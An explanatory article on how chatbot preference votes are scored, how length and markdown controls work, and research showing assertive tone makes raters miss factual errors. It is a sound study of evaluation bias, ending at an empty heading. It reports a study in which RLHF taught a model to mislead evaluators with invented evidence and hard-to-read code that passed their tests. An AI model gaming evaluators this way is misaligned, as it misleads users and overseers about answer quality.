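# Tone preferences that remain after controlling for length and markdown in ratings of AI answers

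## How preference votes are scored and what length and markdown controls remove

A preference vote is a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of chatbots collect such votes to rank their systems against others and to train new ones. The people who vote, or raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary visitors to a website. On average they choose the longer answer, and the one with more headings, lists and bold text. Leaderboards and researchers therefore apply length and markdown controls, which are statistical adjustments that estimate what the preference would be if both answers had equal length and equal use of those elements. (Markdown is the plain-text notation in which language models mark headings, lists and bold text.)

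The usual controls do not measure tone, meaning how an answer sounds apart from its length, layout and factual content. Two answers of the same length can differ in how firmly they state claims, how readily they agree with the user, how friendly they are and whether they contain emoji. Raters may reward any of these differences. Measuring how much they do so requires knowing how votes become scores and what a length adjustment removes.

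### From votes to scores

A widely cited public source of preference votes is Chatbot Arena, a website opened in 2023 by the research organisation LMSYS and now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and receives two answers side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor may continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform picks the two chatbots and shows their names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot sway it. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues say they asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because it is difficult to hold so many users to one grading scale. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

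To turn these votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each chatbot has a strength, β, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two chatbots of equal strength each have a predicted 50% chance of winning a vote, and a difference of 1 gives the stronger one a 73% chance. Analysts choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression in which each vote is one row, with +1 in the left-hand chatbot's column, −1 in the right-hand chatbot's column and zeros elsewhere. Adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes, so analysts set the zero point by convention.

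Leaderboards then rescale the strengths (β) to resemble chess ratings. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government's arena Compar:IA, gives the usual formula, 1000 + 400β / ln 10. A gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning, and a gap of 100 points means a 64% chance. Arena first published scores from Elo, the chess rating system, then switched to Bradley–Terry coefficients because they are better suited to statistical estimation.

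A vote doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer, so a chatbot's β combines the effects of accuracy, length, layout, tone and anything else that influenced raters.

Developers use the same formula to train reward models, which score answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes this use from leaderboards. A leaderboard compares a few dozen chatbots, each with thousands of matches, and only has to estimate their strengths. In reward modelling, each pair of a prompt and an answer is a separate competitor, and the goal is to predict scores for answers nobody has voted on. A neural network takes the prompt and answer as input and outputs a number, r. Training raises σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the predicted probability of the votes that raters cast. The developer then trains a chatbot to produce answers with high r.

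If raters consistently favour a habit, a chatbot trained on their preferences can pick it up, whether or not it makes answers better. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training against those models greatly amplifies a slight initial skew.

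In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model. They collected votes from people, then gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days of training. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. That share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in that round, with a median answer of 61 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). After the second round of training, its median answer was 508 tokens, and it trailed a reference chatbot from NVIDIA by 35 points, down from 207. Those points are already adjusted for length, so either the longer answers also had more in them or the adjustment was incomplete. The chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra, however, held its place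 even though its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305.

### The Arena style control of August 2024

By the summer of 2024 Arena's users were asking why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* answered with an adjusted ranking. The method adds four terms to the regression, one each for answer length in tokens, number of headers, number of list elements and number of bold elements:

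P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z compares the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The fit estimates the βs and γs together. The adjusted leaderboard uses only the βs, so it ranks the chatbots as if every z were zero.

LMSYS computes z for length by dividing the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum, (A − B) / (A + B), and then standardising the result so that one unit is one standard deviation across the votes. The division makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The same formula is cruder for markdown. One list item against none gives 1, and so does twenty against none, so when only one answer has a list, the control does not account for the list's length.

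The γs are in natural log-odds, the unit logistic regression uses. If two answers would otherwise split the votes evenly, a coefficient of γ gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−γ)), which is 56.2% for the length coefficient of 0.249. Dividing a small coefficient by four approximates the gain over 50%. For length, 0.249 / 4 is about 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points.

| Feature | LMSYS 2024, all four terms | Win probability, from 50% | LMSYS 2024, markdown terms only | Huang and colleagues, round 1 | Huang and colleagues, round 2 |
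|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List elements | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold elements | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

These percentages assume a difference of one standard deviation in that feature, with the other terms equal and a starting probability of 50%. The same coefficient changes the probability less when the starting point is further from 50%. For example, a chatbot that would win 80% of the time wins 83.7% of the time if its answers are one standard deviation longer. Starting from 50%, a difference of two standard deviations raises the probability to 62.2% if the effect is linear on the log-odds scale. The standard deviation depends on the set of votes, so a coefficient of 0.25 on another leaderboard may correspond to a larger or smaller difference in word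 count.

Some studies report odds instead. Zilinskas and colleagues found 19.0% higher odds of winning per standard deviation of bold text, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 54.3%. They warn that their coefficients are not numerically comparable with Arena's because they standardise the raw difference between two answers rather than the proportional difference.

The two right-hand columns of the table show the results of applying the same formula to new votes in 2026, and they differ a lot from the 2024 values. Part of the difference is noise. Huang and colleagues had 795 usable votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, and the 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.036 to 0.370. Even so, the interval for lists is entirely above Arena's published value of 0.031 in both rounds. It seems unwise to treat any of these numbers as a fixed property of human taste.

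A coefficient also differs from a raw win rate. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in that first round, but a coefficient of 0.169 raises the chance of winning an even contest only to 54.2%. The raw win rate also reflects other traits of the chatbots that wrote at length, including the quality of their answers and their use of lists and bold text. The regression has separate terms for these.

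The adjustment changed the middle ranks on Arena more than the top ones. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first. Grok-2 mini fell from sixth to eighteenth and GPT-4o mini from sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. Several chatbots can share a rank because Arena places one above another only when their confidence intervals do not overlap. On the subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

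Controlling for length alone brought Claude 3 Opus only to fourteenth, while controlling for markdown alone brought it to eighth, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. How far a chatbot moves depends on the coefficient and on how unusual its answers are in length or markdown, and Opus seems to have lost more votes because of its plain layout than because of its brevity.

Style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025, and other leaderboards have adopted the idea. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, markdown and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With all three controls in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat took the lead. Scale AI lists tone among the things that can sway a rater,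 but its ranking doesn't control for it.

Further terms are easy to add. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site added two in May 2026 for votes that it had begun to collect inside ordinary chats. One is for a bias towards the left-hand answer, and the other is for chatbots from the same company as the earlier turns of the conversation. In August 2025, Arena dropped the style terms from its leaderboard for answers built from web search and went back to plain Bradley–Terry scores, after noticing that style had different effects on those answers.

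### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The same approach had appeared a few months earlier for AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what the chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with terms for the chatbot's identity, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and computed the win rate from the other terms.

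Their length term differs from Arena's in two ways. It passes the standardised length difference through the tanh function, which flattens out, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than later ones. It also has a separate coefficient for each chatbot. A mild penalty keeps that coefficient small, because otherwise a developer could truncate the answers on which a chatbot does badly, and the correction would attribute the losses to length.

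To test length control, the researchers told chatbots either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. On the original benchmark, one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. With length control, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena over 38 chatbots also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). That Arena ranking predates style control, so it still reflected voters' own preference for length. If length control brought the judge's verdicts closer to those votes, the judge had probably favoured length more strongly than people did.

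### What can survive the controls

None of these regressions includes tone, and a property that the analysts leave out does not drop out of the votes. Part of it goes to whichever measured feature accompanies it. Suppose that length and assertiveness (the degree to which an answer states its claims as settled) each add to the log-odds of a vote, with coefficients γ_L and γ_T, and that they have a correlation of ρ. An analyst who measures length alone will find a length coefficient of roughly

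γ_L + ρ × γ_T

In an invented example, length has an effect of 0.15, assertiveness has an effect of 0.20, and the correlation between them is 0.5. An analyst who leaves out assertiveness would estimate the length effect at 0.25, almost exactly the figure that Arena published, but two fifths of that estimate would come from assertiveness. Setting the length term to zero would then remove that part of the tone effect too. Conversely, a study of assertiveness that ignores length would report an effect of about 0.275 instead of 0.20.

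The correlation can also be negative. Hedges, phrases such as "I think" or "probably" that mark uncertainty, add words, so a more assertive answer may well be shorter. With a correlation of −0.5, each effect partly masks the other, so the length coefficient falls to 0.05 and a study of tone that leaves out length finds 0.125.

The estimated effect of one measured feature can shrink when others are added to the model. In Arena's own regression, the coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added. On Compar:IA, headers are associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning when they are the only formatting feature in the model, but 9.1% when bold text, lists, emoji and code blocks are included. Scale AI found that raters favoured answers that took longer to load. The company suspects that people associate the wait with a more thorough answer, but acknowledges that an unmeasured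 factor may be responsible.

A chatbot's β can also include the effect of its habitual tone. If one chatbot is always cheerful, the regression can't separate the effect of its cheerfulness from that of its other fixed qualities, so the style-controlled score includes both. The French data suggest how much habits of presentation can matter. Bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning when the regression had no terms for individual chatbots, and 11.0% higher odds when it did. Much of the apparent reward for bold text was therefore a difference between chatbots that use it a lot and chatbots that don't.

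One remedy is to measure tone and add it to the scoring model as a separate term, as Arena later did for sentiment. The term's coefficient measures how much more often raters chose, say, the more assertive answer, with length, markdown and the identity of the chatbots held constant. Although it comes from real votes on real prompts, it remains an association, because answers that differ in tone may also differ in correctness. LMSYS likewise warned that length can accompany real quality.

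A matched rewrite addresses that problem by experiment. The researcher changes one property of an answer, keeps the rest as fixed as possible, and compares the verdicts on the two versions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this for length with mathematics questions, where an answer can grow to several hundred words and still be correct. An older reward model scored the wordy version higher, while some current ones overcorrected and scored it lower. Keeping the other properties fixed is difficult. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that an expansion that adds no information may still alter fluency or style. Tone is even harder to isolate, since deleting "probably" from a sentence shortens the answer by a word and also changes what it claims. If the claim is in fact uncertain, the rewrite makes the answer less accurate.

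Researchers can also instruct a chatbot to answer in a different tone and see how its win rate changes. This is easy to do, and it estimates what a developer would gain by adding the instruction. But the chatbot writes a new answer, which may be longer or shorter and may contain different facts. AlpacaEval shows this problem with instructions about length rather than tone. After its length correction, an older GPT-4 model still had a win rate of 21.6% when asked to be concise and 33.8% when asked to be detailed. The two win rates would have been equal if the request for brevity had changed only length and the correction had fully removed the effect of length. Either the short answers left out content that would have raised their win rate, or the correction was too weak, and the win rates alone don't show which.

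## Assertive wording and the factual errors raters miss

Tone may affect what raters notice as well as what they prefer. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had chatbots answer in a more or less assertive tone and asked people to mark the mistakes. The raters marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers' own check found more.

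### How much factual errors count in an overall score

Before varying the tone, the researchers asked what an overall score measures. They listed ten types of error that any chatbot should avoid. An answer can be harmful, ungrammatical or repetitive. It can go off topic, ignore the requested format, refuse a reasonable request, or exceed a chatbot's scope, for example by offering to make a phone call. It can also make a false statement about the world (a factuality error), misreport something in the prompt (an inconsistency error), or contradict itself (a contradiction error).

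The prompts were for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four chatbots wrote most of the 900 answers, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. Crowdworkers marked each type of error as present or absent. A different group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

Using separate groups matters because looking for errors can change a person's overall score. To measure this, Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the people who had marked errors. For almost every error type, those scores correlated more strongly with the error marks than the other group's scores did. They call this a priming effect, but part of the difference may arise simply because a person's general impression of an answer affects both judgments.

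The researchers then used Lasso regression, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero, to predict the second group's scores from the first group's error marks. Each remaining coefficient is the expected drop in score when an error of that type is present. Six of the ten error types had an effect. Refusals lowered scores the most, and factuality and inconsistency errors lowered them much less. The other four types were also the rarest, so the data were unlikely to reveal any effect they had.

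Raters may notice a false statement and not mind it much, or they may not notice it. The regression can't separate these possibilities because it uses only the errors that crowdworkers marked. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about any other type. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement pulls an estimated coefficient towards zero.

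Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided part of this problem by planting the errors. They had GPT-4 write answers of about 100 words to 40 general questions, some correct and some with several major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings. Correct answers scored 1091 and answers with several major errors scored 1025, a gap at which the correct answer would be expected to win 59% of comparisons. When 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 comparisons, the scores were 1162 and 892, which raises the expected win rate to 83%. The crowdworkers also rated the answers with major errors above correct answers of about 50 words, which scored 970. Wu and Aji didn't vary the tone, but their result suggests that the low weight of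 factual errors isn't limited to one regression.

### Error marks in assertive and cautious answers

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues placed an instruction before the prompt and hid it from the raters. To lower assertiveness, they told the chatbot to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. To raise it, they told the chatbot to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, as if it were very knowledgeable. They also tested one instruction asking for simple language, another asking for complex language, and a baseline with no added instruction.

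Answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, a chatbot from Meta, replaced the reference texts. There were 1,500 answers, about 300 per condition. One group of raters marked errors, a second gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although the group also rated simply worded answers as less assertive.

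A chatbot that pretends to be ignorant may make more or fewer real mistakes, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each error type and used these "expert" marks as an estimate of the truth. The table compares the share of answers in which ordinary raters marked an error (the perceived error rate) with the share in which the researchers found one (the expert error rate). It leaves out answers that raters had marked as refusals.

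| Instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: experts | Raters / experts | Inconsistencies: raters | Inconsistencies: experts | Raters / experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 8.5% | 14.6% | 58% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 2.6% | 19.3% | 13% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% | 4.1% | 16.7% | 25% |
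| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% | 2.4% | 10.2% | 24% |

The rate of factual errors marked by raters fell from 7.1% for cautious answers to 2.2% for assertive ones, while the rate marked by experts rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. The gap was 5.4 percentage points for cautious answers, 16.1 at baseline and 22.3 for assertive answers. Language complexity had no comparable effect. Raters marked 20% to 24% as many factual errors as experts did when the language was simple or complex, close to the 21% at baseline.

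The error rates from the expert checks are based on small samples. Each condition had about 60 of the 300 checked answers, and the percentages are consistent with counts of 12 in 59 at baseline, 6 in 48 for low assertiveness and 14 in 57 for high assertiveness. The 95% intervals are roughly 6% to 25% for low assertiveness and 15% to 37% for high assertiveness. These counts are too small to show that assertive answers contain more errors.

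The finding about raters doesn't depend on that. If raters had been equally good at judging both kinds of answer, a fall from 7.1% to 2.2% would mean that assertive answers had about a third as many errors as cautious ones. The experts found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The 95% interval for the experts' ratio runs from roughly 0.8 to 4.7, so even its lower end is well above a third. The raters' percentages are also uncertain, but a rough calculation that allows for this still shows a difference too large to attribute to chance.

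### Why the ratio is not a detection rate

The ratios in the table do not mean that raters caught 57% of the factual errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones. They compare two totals, and a rater's mark counts towards the perceived error rate even if the answer is correct. Let e be the expert error rate, d the share of wrong answers that raters mark, and f the share of correct answers that they mark by mistake. The perceived error rate is then

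p = d × e + f × (1 − e)

The ratio p / e equals the detection rate d only if the false-alarm rate f is zero. Any false alarms put d below the ratio, so the ratio is an upper limit on d. That limit is 9% for assertive answers and 57% for cautious ones. Raters could have caught 9% of the wrong answers in both groups and still produced the published rates, if they also marked as wrong 6.8% of the correct cautious answers and almost none of the correct assertive ones.

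Assertive wording may therefore lead raters to miss real errors, or cautious wording may lead them to suspect errors that aren't there. Either would distort a comparison of two chatbots' accuracy. False alarms are plausible because raters in the first experiment marked factual errors in 8.3% of the reference texts, a higher rate than for any of the chatbots, though some of those errors may have been real.

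The ratio also understates what an individual reader notices. In the first experiment, four people marked each answer and the most common verdict counted, with a tie counting as half an error. The second experiment had a similar design. If each of four raters independently spots 20% of errors, a panel scored this way catches only about 10%.

Measuring how often raters miss errors requires answers already known to be wrong. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) describes a study in which 12 programmers judged ChatGPT's answers to coding questions. They could search the web and run the code, but they failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. When the researchers asked why, seven of the 12 mentioned the logical, insightful explanations and the thorough, readable solutions. The study measured missed errors directly, but its sample was small and it did not compare assertive answers with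 hesitant ones.

### The halo explanation

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each type of error. Psychologists call this a halo effect. An early description is Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), which examined ratings of employees at two industrial companies. The ratings for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were all highly correlated, and to a very similar degree. Thorndike concluded that the raters could not judge each quality separately and relied on a general feeling about the person.

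Correlations can't prove a halo effect, because good qualities may really occur together. Nisbett and Wilson tested for one experimentally in *The Halo Effect* (1977). They showed 118 students a videotaped interview with a Belgian psychology instructor, who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found the instructor's appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Another 34 students watched the tapes without sound and rated the instructor's appearance almost the same in both versions, so the difference came from the soundtrack.

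Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson questioned denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected these ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that the instructor's appearance, mannerisms and accent had caused their dislike. If chatbot raters are no better at explaining their own judgments, asking them whether tone influenced them will not establish whether it did.

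Hosking and colleagues ran a similar test in their first experiment. As an attention check, they showed some raters an answer that the chatbot had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but its statements no less true, and they had told raters to judge factuality regardless of the prompt. Raters still marked more factual errors and contradictions in these answers, but not more repetition, refusals or formatting errors. A poor impression of an answer seems to have affected the judgments that take effort but not the easier ones.

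In the second experiment, however, tone also affected how raters judged repetition, which takes no outside knowledge to spot. Raters marked 1.2% of the assertive answers as repetitive, while experts marked 10.5%. At baseline, raters marked 3.2% and experts 5.1%. Lack of expertise therefore can't fully explain what the raters missed.

Lack of time could also contribute. The instructions told raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater would have had less than three minutes to read a prompt and two answers and check both for seven types of error. A rater in a hurry may well start by looking up the statements that sound unsure, and would then find fewer errors in assertive answers even without a halo effect.

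### What else the instructions changed

Both explanations depend on tone being the important difference between the groups, but the instructions changed other things too. The researchers did not hold length fixed, and they noticed that the low-assertiveness answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why experts found a low rate of errors in those answers. Length could also explain part of the high rate that raters found, because across the study's answers, raters marked more factual errors in short and long answers than in medium-length ones.

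The low-assertiveness instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the main analysis and report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. But excluding them makes the groups less comparable, because the remaining cautious answers come disproportionately from prompts and chatbots where the instruction did not cause a refusal.

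Those remaining answers also seem to have been worse in other ways. The experts found relevance errors in 14.6% of them, compared with 10.2% of baseline answers and 5.3% of high-assertiveness answers. If a poor impression leads raters to mark factual errors, they will mark more of them in answers that stray from the topic, whatever the tone.

One prompt asked how to make sloe gin. With no added instruction, Cohere's chatbot Command 52B gave a recipe. Under the low-assertiveness instruction, it claimed to know little about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The two answers therefore differ in content as well as tone. Experiments that keep the content or length of an answer fixed avoid this problem. In one of them, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people noticed fewer reasoning errors when the tone was confident.

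The expert marks are open to a different objection, because the experts were the researchers themselves. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, acknowledges that they had a vested interest in the study and says this is why they checked carefully. Hosking does not mention any attempt to hide from them which instruction had produced an answer, and the tone would often have revealed it. Researchers who expect to find hidden errors in assertive answers may check those answers more closely.

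The large gap at baseline is easier to believe because careful checkers have found similar gaps elsewhere. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers rechecked 500 summaries that an existing dataset had labelled as factually consistent, using a language model to suggest possible errors, and found inconsistencies in 128. The checkers were again the researchers, and the result is not evidence about whether an assertive tone widens the gap.

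All five chatbots that Hosking and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier. Current chatbots make fewer mistakes on simple prompts like these, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot whatever tone the answer takes. The effect may well run in the same direction, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

### Assertiveness, quality scores and training

Raters also gave higher overall scores to answers that seemed more assertive. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causal direction is unclear, since assertive answers may be better or good answers may seem more assertive. The wording of the question makes the second more likely, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and people probably find good answers persuasive. Some prompts were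 also for product descriptions, which are supposed to sound assertive.

The correlation does not control for length, which regressions on large sets of votes can do. Raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. The effect of the instructions is better evidence, despite the flaws already described. High assertiveness raised quality scores slightly, and low assertiveness produced the worst-rated answers, so raters may have penalised cautious answers more than they rewarded assertive ones.

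The researchers compared Llama 2 13B Chat with Command 52B to see whether training on such preferences makes chatbots more assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 against a reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Cohere had trained Command on preference scores without RLHF. Raters found Llama 2's answers more assertive than Command's answers with the same quality score.

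Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. The two chatbots differ in size, training data and developer, and any of these could explain the result. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, so the comparison favours their employer's product. The result does have a plausible mechanism, though, because *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models favour answers that express high confidence, regardless of quality.

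*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner test by comparing the same model before and after RLHF. It used answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages, all of which could be checked for correctness. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. With a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% before RLHF to 70.2% after it. With a reward model built for the task, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, where evaluators had ten minutes, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases.

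These are true miss rates, and Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly. But the researchers did not measure assertiveness, and tone may have had little to do with the change. After RLHF, the model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

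*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows families of models through successive stages of training. In the TÜLU 3 family, confident errors rose from 1.16% after training on example answers to 2.79% after further training on preference data. Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to its own words. A model can assign a high probability to a sentence that contains "probably", so the increase does not show that the wording became more assertive.

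## Confident and hedged versions of the same answer

When Hosking and colleagues told chatbots to sound cautious or authoritative, the content of the answers changed along with the tone. Matched rewrites avoid most of that problem, because the claim stays the same and only the expressed certainty changes. Here is an invented example, an answer to someone who asks whether boiling tap water removes nitrate:

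| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Hedged | Boiling probably doesn't remove nitrate from tap water. It possibly raises the concentration, because water evaporates and the nitrate stays behind. |
| Neutral | Boiling doesn't remove nitrate from tap water. It raises the concentration, because water evaporates and the nitrate stays behind. |
| Confident | Boiling definitely doesn't remove nitrate from tap water. It clearly raises the concentration, because water evaporates and the nitrate stays behind. |

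The hedged and confident versions have 21 words each and the neutral one has 19, so length controls would barely distinguish them. All three also state the same facts, although a writer who adds "probably" commits to less.

Rewording an answer like this can affect four outcomes that are often all called trust. Belief is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be correct. Error detection is whether the reader notices a mistake, for example if the answer had included the false claim that boiling removes nitrate. Reliance is whether the reader acts on the answer, in this case by looking for another way to treat the water. Preference is whether the reader chooses this answer over another, which is what a leaderboard vote records. These outcomes don't necessarily change together. For example, a reader may doubt the hedged version, look the matter up, and make a better decision as a result,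 but still vote for the confident version.

### Noticing errors

*Critical or Compliant?* tested whether 800 crowdworkers in the United States could detect errors in an AI system's reasoning. Each worker saw one example containing an image with a short description of a social situation, the system's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its verdict. The researchers left some explanations intact and planted one error in each of the others by removing a necessary step, contradicting an earlier statement or inventing a detail. They then assigned a tone at random. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident versions used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average.

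Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Participants reported errors about 10 percentage points less often in confident explanations than in hedged ones. The published intervals imply a 95% range of roughly 1 to 19 points for that difference.

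These rates seem to include the intact explanations. Participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations and 15.5% of the intact ones, and the three rates in the table average 46%, which is too low for flawed explanations alone. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, the same ambiguity as in Hosking and colleagues' results. In the paper's regression, the odds of an error report with a confident tone were 0.61 times the odds with a neutral tone. But the model includes interactions and uses intact explanations as its reference category, so under the usual coding that figure would describe false alarms only. The drop was largest for explanations with a missing step, which is better evidence that a confident tone hides real errors. Missing steps were also the hardest errors to notice, with a detection rate of 39.4%, compared with 69.0% for contradictions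 and 66.3% for invented details.

"Error" is also a loose term when the question is moral. When an intact explanation ended in the verdict the source dataset marks as correct, 4% of participants reported an error, compared with 27% when it ended in the opposite verdict. Some people evidently reported an error because they disagreed with the conclusion.

The paper concludes that a confident tone leaves agreement and trust largely unchanged, but the study may have been too small to show a change. Among people who read a flawed explanation, the average trust rating was 3.12 for those who missed the error and 1.99 for those who caught it. If missing an error raises trust by that full difference of 1.13, a 10-point fall in detection would raise average trust by only about 0.11. The observed difference between hedged and confident explanations was 0.14, with a margin of error of nearly 0.2 on each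 average. For agreement, the same calculation gives a rise of 0.08, which matches the table. The ratings are also weak evidence about reliance, because nobody had to act on a verdict.

### Believing the answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured belief directly and varied wording separately from length. In the main experiment on wording, 179 people read language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some gave no explanation, and others gave a short or long one. With GPT-3.5, the short explanations had a median of 34 words and the long ones 115.

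Participants' confidence rose with each step in wording from "not sure" to "sure", and with each step in length. The evidence for both wording steps was very strong, with Bayes factors above 100, meaning the data were more than 100 times as probable if the difference was real. The Bayes factor for long explanations over short ones was 25. The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have put more confidence in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with 50% by guessing.

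The confident and hedged explanations can differ in content as well as tone. In one physics example, the instruction to sound unsure led GPT-3.5 to suggest that two carts that had stuck together might be moving in different directions. The answers without explanations avoid this problem because the "sure" and "not sure" versions differ by a single word.

Hedges helped people judge whether an answer was correct when the hedges matched the model's own uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this effect using only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the probability that the model assigned to its answer. In that subset, participants judged the answers' correctness better than people who had read the models' default explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. They could tell from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they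 did not know a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response. Beliefs changed most after detailed responses with medium confidence. Highly confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position but were less effective at making them switch sides. Low-confidence responses more often moved people away from it. Misreading often caused such shifts. Some readers had not understood which side the AI was on, so a hedge may obscure a claim as well as weaken it.

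Readers can also infer more doubt from a hedge than the chatbot's usage implies. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. If the chatbot's estimate is accurate, a reader who takes "likely" to mean about 65% will be too sceptical.

### Relying on right and wrong answers

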